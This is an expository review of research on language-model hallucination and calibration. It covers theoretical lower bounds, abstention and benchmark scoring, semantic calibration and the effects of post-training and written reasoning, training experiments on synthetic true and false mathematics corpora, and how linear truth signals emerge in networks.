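Calibration here means agreement with the source. If we group together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability, the model is calibrated when its total probability for each group equals the source's total. This is a weak requirement. Kalai and Vempala point out that a weather forecaster can meet the equivalent for rain forecasts by giving the yearly average chance of rain every day.

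A model that only repeats its corpus fails even this requirement, because it assigns zero probability to every unseen statement, while the source assigns those statements a combined 20 per cent. A calibrated model therefore has to put some probability on statements it has never seen. If nothing in the corpus shows which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

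Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate the resulting bound clearly. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{missing mass}\;-\;\text{miscalibration}\;-\;\frac{2K}{\eta\,|U|},$$

where $K$ is the largest number of true statements the source could make and $|U|$ is the number of possible statements that the corpus lacks. Suppose there are 10,000 unseen statements for every true one, and take $\eta=0.05$. The last term is then 0.004, so a perfectly calibrated model with a missing mass of 20 per cent hallucinates at least 19.6 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent probability.

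The bound needs four assumptions:

- Every statement in the corpus is true.
- True statements are rare among all plausible ones.
- Given the corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.
- Given the corpus, every unseen statement has the same expected probability of coming from the source.

Errors in the corpus would probably make matters worse, so assuming that it is all true is harmless. Dropping the last assumption weakens the bound, because its final term then grows with the number of statements in the corpus. In the example, the bound would fall to zero at about 100 statements.

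The result depends mainly on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, since knowing a hundred people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. But it is wrong for a statement such as 572 < 120523. A model can get that comparison right without having seen it, by learning how numbers work. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic, as opposed to arbitrary, and see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on them.

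### Saying something new

Das and Srivastava show that, within the same framework, a model that gives up calibration can avoid hallucination only if it also stops saying anything new. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its corpus. Every hallucination is an innovation, because the corpus contains only truths, and almost every innovation is a hallucination. At most $K$ of the $|U|$ unseen statements are true, and each is equally likely to be, so any unseen statement the model produces is false with a probability of at least $1-K/|U|$, which is 99.99 per cent in the example.

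Das and Srivastava also show that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate multiplied by $1-K/(\eta|U|)$, which is 0.998 in the example. This bound doesn't need the last of the four assumptions and doesn't include the size of the corpus, so more data helps only if it makes the model produce fewer new statements. The result is weaker when they convert it back into missing mass, because they divide by $K+1$. A realistic source can produce millions of true statements, so the guarantee is then close to zero.

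Das and Srivastava tested the idea on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. Human and machine judges decided whether each output could be a review, and the share of outputs that failed closely tracked the share that were new. But such models can barely learn a rule. A network that has learned to add can produce countless sums missing from its training data, nearly all of them correct, so "new" nearly means "false" only for arbitrary facts. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

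### From judging an answer to producing one

In the original framework, the model generates text without a prompt and cannot answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts and the option to answer "I don't know", and replaces the original argument with a more general one. The new argument is that any model that produces answers can also be used to judge whether an answer is valid, so if judging validity is hard, the model must make mistakes when it produces answers. A revised version was published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

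The argument runs as follows:

1. Make up a test in which half the items are valid answers from the training source and half are errors, drawn evenly from all the plausible errors.
2. Let the model judge each item. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it.
3. Count how often this judge is wrong.

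For any model at all, whatever its design,

$$\text{error rate of answers}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate of judge}\;-\;\frac{|V|}{|E|}\;-\;\delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid answers. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between how often the model and the source produce answers that the judge accepts.

For example, suppose that 80 per cent of questions are about birthdays the model has learned perfectly. The other 20 per cent are about people who are not in its training data, and for them it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. An unknown person's true birthday gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge wrongly rejects it. The judge makes no other mistakes. Half of the test items are valid answers and the judge rejects a fifth of those,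 so it is wrong on 10 per cent of all items. Doubling that and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum error rate of 19.7 per cent for the model. Its actual error rate is 364/365 of 20 per cent, or 19.9 per cent.

Next-token training tends to make $\delta$ small. One way to adjust a model is to multiply the probabilities of all the accepted answers by a common factor, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to one. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from one. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change to the factor would lower the loss, so training has missed an easy improvement.

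### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues use this reduction to recover the link to the Good–Turing estimate. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once, but their number indicates how many other facts it never saw.

The full theorem assumes that each right answer is random and independent of the others, that there is one way to write it, and that questions arrive as often as they do in training. With $N$ training examples and a share $s$ seen once, it guarantees with 99 per cent probability that

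$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

The figure "at least 20 per cent" is rounded, because the bound also subtracts a term in $N$. With a million examples, that term is 12 percentage points, so a calibrated model's guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8 per cent. With a billion examples, the minimum is about 19 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate hardly exceeds $s$, so the bound can't be raised much. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

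The bound is close to zero for facts that are repeated often. Most country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so almost none appear only once, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound can also be low for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, because they follow rules. A judge that has learned the rule can accept or reject strings it has never seen, and when the judge makes few errors, the theorem is consistent with the model making few.

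The theory doesn't guarantee that a model will make few errors, because a network can be badly suited to a rule. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, although the answer is 1. Language models read tokens rather than letters, and DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as something like D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. References to books and articles are a harder case for the theory. Authors, publishers and other scholars mention the same publication many times, so few publications should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that networks represent such titles poorly, which means that missing mass is only part of the explanation.

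### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because those are the models that training pushes towards calibration with the text. They disagree with several writers who have concluded from results like these that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program with a table of known questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else, which would never hallucinate.

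In the birthday example, if the model says "I don't know" about the people it has never read about, it makes no errors, but it stops imitating the training text, which always gives a date. The judge accepts all of the model's answers, compared with 80 per cent of the source's, so $\delta$ is 0.20 and the bound falls below zero. This is why post-training, which can reward something other than imitation, is the natural place to teach abstention.

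Whether post-training does teach it depends on what developers reward. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

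o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and 76.7 per cent wrong, so the difference lay mostly in when it answered.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t=0.75$, the penalty is three points. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a stated penalty equivalent to three points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. So a model needs a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right, as well as permission to abstain.

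Even a crude estimate of this kind helps. In the same experiment, each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that errors fell from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions, while correct answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent. Disagreement between a model's answers is therefore a useful sign of error.

### Measuring confidence in what an answer means

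The theorems concern agreement with a source that is always right. Real corpora contain errors, so researchers have to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Early work used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D) whose probability can serve as the model's confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that larger base models were better calibrated on such questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) compared the model before and after reinforcement learning. Its plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well but the later version's did not.

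Measuring a model's confidence in free-form answers requires grouping them by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues show the model five worked examples before each question, sample 50 replies, and reduce each reply to a short form. For mathematics, a program extracts the final number or expression. For trivia, a second language model extracts the answer and judges whether two answers mean the same, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" count together. The model's confidence is the largest group's share of the replies, and the model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy.

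Next-token training does not refer to these groups, so it is surprising that a base model would be calibrated on them. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Ignoring how the answers are worded, its average loss is $-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3=0.696$ nats. If it lowered its confidence to 60 per cent, the loss would fall to 0.673. It could do this without learning any new facts, by giving less probability to every wording of its most likely answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

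Two further steps are less secure. The first is the assumption that training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, which is plausible but unproved in general. The second is the claim that this adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. A network that will produce some version of "Paris" 70 per cent of the time must in effect have that figure available at the start, because the first token already has to reflect the adjustment. It doesn't need information about whether Paris is correct.

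This gives a testable prediction that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or a sentence. There is no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which doesn't use a proper scoring rule, or when a model works through a problem in writing and can't predict its answer in advance.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Size made little difference. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy across base models. This differs from the earlier multiple-choice results, perhaps because a small model has to learn what the letters A to D stand for before its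 probabilities for them mean anything.

They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and three styles of answer, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted badly, the model tended to be badly calibrated. Most of those cases involved written reasoning. This is a correlation across only 15 combinations of model size and answer style, on one set of problems, but it supports the explanation as well as the prediction.

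### The effect of post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six base models with their own post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, the researchers sort answers into ten bands by confidence, take the gap in each band, and weight it by the number of answers there. They include all four options for every question, so a model should have low confidence in the wrong ones. The figures below use the same plain prompt for both versions, without chat formatting:

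| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 6.2 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 10.3 | 22.3 |
| Average | 68.1% | 71.8% | 6.2 | 19.3 |

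The paper gives the average increases in accuracy and calibration error as 3.7 and 13.1 "%", but the table shows that these are percentage points. In relative terms, accuracy rose by about 5 per cent while calibration error more than tripled. The increase in error varied widely between models, from 2 points for the larger Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma. Chat formatting raised the average error further, to 22.0 points, but the training caused most of the total increase.

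However, base models are poorly calibrated when they state their confidence in text. When the researchers asked the six base models to print a percentage for each option, the average calibration error was 39 points, compared with 6 for the probabilities of the answer letters. After tuning, the error for printed percentages was 55 points with the plain prompt and 61 in chat format. A printed percentage is also text, so next-token training makes it resemble the numbers people write in similar contexts.

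Tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The gap averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. When the researchers presented each of four options as the model's own answer, its confidence in them added up to between 198 and 315 per cent, although only one could be right. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

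It is less clear which part of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and one trained on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but one trained further on people's preferences between answers was not. That fits their theory, because training on examples still uses the cross-entropy loss. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports that training on examples alone made several models overconfident on MMLU.

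The results are compatible if calibration carries over only to questions like those in the latest training data. Huang and colleagues similarly attribute their finding to the example conversations and exam questions coming from different distributions. They reduced the calibration error with label smoothing, which changes the training target to give the correct next token slightly less than full probability and share the rest among all tokens. This hardly affected accuracy. It reduced the error much less in Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters than in one with 8 billion.

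### The effect of written reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems. The models' most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up a modest share of the 50 replies because many attempts went wrong in different ways. Post-trained models that reasoned in writing were also underconfident on the school problems, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. Reasoning can therefore improve a model's answers while worsening its calibration, because the extra steps change the answer in ways the model couldn't predict at the start.

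Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from instruction-trained and reasoning models. Of the four confidence measures they compared, only agreement among ten sampled answers matched accuracy well. They present this as an extension of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, but it fits poorly with that work's finding that both post-training and written reasoning can break calibration.

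Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately, including many wrong options that are easy to reject. They also summarised results across models mainly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if confidence is consistently too high or too low. They left base models out of this part of the study because those models couldn't follow the long-answer format. Together, the two studies support using agreement between answers as a guide to which ones to trust, but not reading 80 per cent agreement as an 80 per cent chance of being right.

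A single answer's token probabilities were much less informative. Many of the instruction-trained models Müller and colleagues tested put nearly all the probability on one option, whether it was right or wrong. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an answer early and did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in writing and kept more varied probabilities. The developers haven't published enough about their training to explain the difference.

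### Calibration without accuracy

Base Gemma 3 4B got about half of the MMLU questions right, while the 27-billion-parameter version got 73 per cent right. But the smaller model had the lower calibration error, at 6.2 points.

Two calibrated models with the same accuracy can differ in usefulness. For example, one model might answer 1,000 questions with 50 per cent confidence in each answer and get 500 right. Another might answer the same questions with 90 per cent confidence in 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 10 per cent confidence in the other 500, of which 50 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated and right half the time, but only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to rely on.

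A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence does not help to separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every answer 100 per cent confidence and 95 per cent are right, its error is only 5 points. On a harder exam where 40 per cent are right, the same confidence gives an error of 60 points. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend examining the distribution of a model's confidence as well as the average error.

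### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model, so a model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may not be on another. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 70 per cent confidence. Half are on common topics, where it is right 90 per cent of the time, and half are on rare topics, where it is right 50 per cent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but overconfident by 20 percentage points on the rare topics alone.

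Training would remove this fault if the network could distinguish the two kinds of question, because separate confidences of 90 and 50 per cent would give a lower loss. Nakkiran and colleagues make the same point more generally: to be calibrated on each of two sets of questions, a model has to distinguish the sets as well as predict its own answers. By this reasoning, a model should stay calibrated on unfamiliar questions if it can distinguish them from familiar ones and its training included enough similar cases for it to learn how often it is wrong on them.

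The most encouraging evidence concerns hard facts asked in an ordinary form. SimpleQA's authors chose its questions because earlier OpenAI models found them difficult, and base models answering them directly were still well calibrated in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues. Their answers were often wrong, but their confidence was correspondingly low. (Accuracy on rare facts is a separate matter, since a model can know that it is guessing and still have no better answer.)

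Nakkiran and colleagues expect even base models to be poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, because its questions were deliberately chosen to target popular misconceptions. The common answer is right less often on these questions than in the training text, but their topics and wording can be ordinary, so a model may be unable to detect the difference. If it has learned that confident, widely repeated answers are usually true, it will be confidently wrong on these questions.

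Models are also poorly calibrated on questions that require several steps of expert reasoning. Müller and colleagues found that token probabilities were substantially worse calibrated on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions, most models on the mid-2025 leaderboard had calibration errors above 70 per cent, and all answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. But these were mainly post-trained models, so the figures don't separate the effect of unfamiliar questions from that of post-training.

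Base models answering directly might do better, but they solve such problems poorly that way, and the explanation of their calibration depends on a condition that written reasoning removes. Events after the training corpus ends are also difficult, because the model has no text from that period showing how often its guesses come true. Forecasting scores test its confidence on those events.

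## Training experiments with true and false text

Nobody knows how much of the internet is false, or how much of the falsehood follows a pattern. Both affect what a model learns, and researchers can control both by writing the corpus themselves. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) wrote a corpus of mathematics and trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on it from scratch. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. Correct and wrong solutions look alike and are equally common, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would favour neither.

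In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. For instance, the step 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11 instead. In another version, every problem of a given type contains the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The wrong solutions are then a coherent falsehood, which is false text that a model can learn to predict because it follows one consistent rule.

### Scoring the right answer against every possible error

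The usual test compares how well a model predicts the correct solution to a problem and one wrong solution. Pair accuracy is the share of problems on which the model predicts the correct solution better. When the errors were random, pair accuracy was 87.4 per cent for a model with 86 million parameters, which looks like a strong preference for truth.

But a problem in this corpus has 12 possible errors on average. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will occur. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one about 4 per cent. The correct solution then has the higher probability in every pair, even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable. The same thing happened with the thirteen answers when the errors were evenly scattered. Adding more possible errors raises pair accuracy further without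 changing the total probability of a wrong answer.

Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong solution that the error-writing program could produce and adds up their probabilities:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{error}_i)}.$$

A model that matches the frequencies scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, however many errors are possible. The results are averages over four training runs:

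| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Summed share, random errors | Summed share, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's summed share is 9 points above the no-preference level, while pair accuracy is 37 points above it. In smaller models, the summed share shows no preference for the correct solution.

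The very low shares in the smallest models probably reflect weak mathematical ability more than a preference for errors. On a related corpus with no false rule in it, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 99.7 per cent of the summed probability to correct answers, but the 3.5-million-parameter model assigned them only 64.1 per cent. The rest went to errors that never occurred in training.

On a second corpus, in which each text has either a right or a wrong solution, the 86-million-parameter model scored 59.4 per cent, and the advantage appeared from 12 million parameters. However, the figures in the table come from problems the models had trained on. On unseen problems in a larger experiment, the 86-million-parameter model scored only 45.5 per cent, and a clear advantage appeared only at 418 million parameters, in models with a newer design, Qwen3. A model of almost the same size with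 an older design, based on GPT-2, scored 51.2 per cent, which is too close to 50 to settle whether the effect depends on the design. So the preference for truth over random errors is real in some settings, but modest.

### Consistent errors and unequal frequency

The correct solution had no advantage over consistent errors at any model size. Its shares in the table are slightly below 50 per cent because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one a 49.3 per cent share. Each problem has only one wrong solution here, so the result can't be distorted by probability being split among several wrong solutions.

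Krestnikov found the same thing with ordinary prose. He took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made false copies with a fixed set of substitutions, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of both, models predicted the true version of a new paragraph better than the false one in only 46 to 49 per cent of cases.

When the falsehood is consistent, a small majority of false solutions in the training text is enough to make a model favour them. In the smallest models, raising the proportion of consistently wrong solutions from 50 to 60 per cent led the models to favour the wrong solution in 72 per cent of pairs. At 80 per cent wrong, they favoured it in 90 per cent of pairs.

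Random errors were much less effective, even in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model matching the frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 20 per cent. The 86-million-parameter model assigned it 36 per cent. The errors together still received more probability than the correct solution, but that probability was divided among them.

Models with 86 million parameters, always choosing the most probable next token, solved 52.8 per cent of test problems after training on text with random errors and 35.5 per cent after training on text with consistent errors. Some of that gap may come from the decoding rule rather than from a preference for truth, since random errors are spread across different wrong answers, which can leave the correct answer as the most probable one.

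### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Random errors take many forms and are unpredictable. To test how much predictability matters, Krestnikov kept the list of possible errors fixed, at about 17 per problem, and changed only the method of choosing one. In the new version, the wrong answer to a multiplication is the right answer plus an offset from a table of ten numbers. The last digit of one number in the problem determines the offset, so a model can learn to predict the error.

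The table gives the correct answer's summed share on unseen problems, using solutions of equal length. A model with no preference would score between 50 and 51.3 per cent.

| How the corpus picks its error | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By one digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

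The correct answer went from about 5 points above the no-preference level to about 7 points below it. When the choice of offset depended on two or three digits, a rule the models learned less well, the correct answer's share was between 47 and 50 per cent. When the choice depended on every number in the problem, the models never learned the rule, and the correct answer kept its advantage.

The correct answer's 43 per cent share at 474 million parameters may mean that training on this corpus made the model less sure of the right answer, rather than that it came to favour the false system. The correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the error that the rule selected. By rough arithmetic, the selected error had about 24 per cent of the total and the unselected errors about 32 per cent. A model that had fully learned the rule would give the unselected errors no probability. The saved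 results can't distinguish the two explanations. The random and digit-based corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at multiplication.

### The compression claims and one exception

The paper's title comes from an explanation that its author no longer considers established. Lowering the loss is equivalent to encoding the text in fewer bits, so one might expect training to favour the set of answers with the shorter description. That would usually be the true set, because one rule covers all the correct answers, while random errors have to be stored one by one. Two experiments designed to test this explanation seemed to support it, but only when the correct answer was scored against a single error.

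One experiment used several competing false rules and assigned them to problems at random. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent, but the summed share stayed at 48 per cent. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90 per cent and the summed share fell to 39 per cent. The other experiment used a single false rule with a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 offsets, and a larger table made the rule longer to describe. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 56 to 72 per cent as the table grew when scored against the one error in the corpus, but fell from 56 to 51 per cent when scored against all possible errors.

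Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false system's description. The revised paper also drops the claims that the preference exists at every model size and that models do worse than chance against consistent errors, a result that was due to length.

The experiment with offsets also produced the one exception to the finding on consistent errors. With a single offset, the false rule is fully consistent because it adds the same number to the first product in every problem. Models still favoured the correct answer in 55.6 per cent of cases at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but there is no tested explanation of why that should matter. Models didn't favour truth over a consistent falsehood in the main conditions, but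 this exception means we can't say they never do.

### Truth as a hidden variable

In these corpora, nothing near a solution indicated whether it was right. Real text often contains such clues. For example, someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis, described in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If this is right, a model can predict text better by working out whether the passage so far is true.

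The paper tests the idea on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. In "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo", for example, the attributes are capitals. A hidden variable determines whether each sequence is truthful. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from all the attributes. The variable is not part of the model's input, but a model that has memorised the capitals can usually infer it from the first pair.

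Suppose there are $A$ possible attributes. A model that ignores the first pair gives the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and every other attribute about $(1-\rho)/A$. A model that has inferred the hidden variable does better in both cases:

1. If the first pair is true, it gives the correct attribute a probability of 1 instead of $\rho$, which saves $-\ln\rho$.
2. If the first pair is false, it gives every attribute a probability of $1/A$ instead of $(1-\rho)/A$, which saves $-\ln(1-\rho)$.
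3. Weighting the savings by how often each case occurs gives the formula quoted earlier, $H_2(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$, which is the entropy of the hidden variable.

The result is exact only in the limit of very many attributes, where a random draw almost never happens to be correct. In nats, the savings are:

| Share of true sequences | Saved after a true pair | Saved after a false pair | Average saving |
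|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.06 |

When 99 per cent of the text is true, inferring the hidden variable reduces prediction loss only slightly on average. About four-fifths of that reduction comes from the rare false sequences, where a model that ignored the first pair would be confidently wrong.

### How a mismatch becomes a linear signal

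The simplest network in the paper has a single layer, and each token has its own marker in the activations. When the trained network reads a subject, it removes that subject's marker and adds the marker of the attribute it has memorised for that subject. When it reads an attribute, it removes that attribute's marker and adds the marker of the subject it belongs to.

For the true pair "France, Paris", the first token contributes "minus France, plus Paris" and the second contributes "minus Paris, plus France", so the terms cancel. For the false pair "France, Rome", the second token contributes "minus Rome, plus Italy", which doesn't cancel the first token's contribution. A false pair therefore produces a longer activation vector than a true one.

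A linear probe can't read length alone, because the leftover markers point in different directions for different facts. The paper proves that no straight boundary separates true from false pairs at this stage. But the network then normalises the activation by dividing it by its length, as transformers routinely do.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose every adjustment has size 1 and the network halves them, because it averages over two tokens. The activation also contains a marker for the current token and one for its position, each of size 1. After a true pair, its length is $\sqrt{1+1}=1.41$. After a false pair, four leftovers of size 0.5 increase this to $\sqrt{1+1+4\times0.25}=1.73$. Dividing by the length changes the position marker from 1 to 0.71 after a true pair and to 0.58 after a false one. A probe can therefore distinguish the pairs just by checking whether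 the marker is above about 0.64.

The same step makes the network more confident in the second attribute after a true pair, because dividing by a smaller length leaves larger numbers. After "France, Rome, Japan", where the first pair is false, its scores for "Paris" and "Tokyo" are tied and its prediction is much less certain.

This signal reflects whether an attribute matches the network's memory, not whether it is true of the world. In the toy corpus, the true attribute of a subject is the one that appears most often with it. If most documents repeated the same error, this mechanism would presumably mark the error as a match and the truth as a mismatch.

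### Two phases of learning and checks on larger models

The researchers also trained all the parts of such a network on 512 subjects, with 99 per cent of the sequences true. The network memorised the attributes within the first 1,000 batches, but was then just as confident after a false pair as after a true one. A linear signal of truth appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million examples, and at roughly the same time the network began to lower its confidence after false pairs. The signal took longer to appear as the share of true sequences rose, which fits the smaller benefit of tracking truth, but it still appeared at 99.9 per cent. When every sequence was true, it didn't appear in networks trained this way.

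Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two phases. The sentences in each pair were either both true or both false, and each model's training data covered only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

To test whether this applies to models trained on real text, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, statements about which languages people speak. The correct answer in the next statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction from false statements to true ones raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false context. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that simply continued the pattern in its prompt would also become less accurate after false examples.

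In Pythia-6.9B, however, the phases overlapped. The researchers tested versions of the model saved at different points in its training. Between step 3,000 and the end of training, the proportion of facts it completed correctly rose from 24 to 88 per cent, and a probe's AUROC for whether the context was true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. (AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks true cases above false ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The probe was already improving while the model was still memorising. The researchers found no evidence that normalisation created the signal in Pythia; the signal built up gradually over many layers. The toy network therefore shows one way a truth signal could arise, but the signal in the larger model seems to have arisen differently.

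### Whether falsehoods cluster in documents

The hypothesis also depends on false claims clustering in real text. As evidence, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* uses an existing dataset in which annotators labelled events in what the paper describes as news articles. About 2.1 per cent of the events are labelled "certain-false". If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both have that label 0.044 per cent of the time. The observed rate was 0.090 per cent, about twice as high.

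But "certain-false" means that the text presents an event as not having happened, not that a claim is false. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who produced the labels for *MAVEN-Fact*, asked annotators whether each event happened according to the text, and told them not to use outside knowledge. In one of their examples, a driver applied the brakes but was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" gets the negative label because, according to the sentence, it did not occur, though the sentence itself may be true. An event that never happened would be labelled "certain-true" if an article reported it as fact.

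The documents come from the corpus that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *MAVEN*, which consists of 4,480 Wikipedia articles rather than news articles. The measurement therefore shows that some Wikipedia articles mention more events that didn't happen than others do. This is expected, since an article about a failed siege or a cancelled launch would mention several. The measurement provides no evidence that false claims cluster.

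The hypothesis may still be right. Conspiracy websites and encyclopaedias surely differ in how often they are wrong, and the behaviour of Llama 3 gives some indirect support. A direct test would have to check claims against the facts and measure how the false ones are distributed across documents.

### Groups of truthful writers

If falsehoods do cluster, it is probably because some writers are more reliable than others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group the sources in their training text by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Sources that tend to be truthful form one group, called a truthful persona. A model then infers from the prompt which group it is imitating and answers accordingly. Unlike the toy network, such a model can use style as well as memorised facts.

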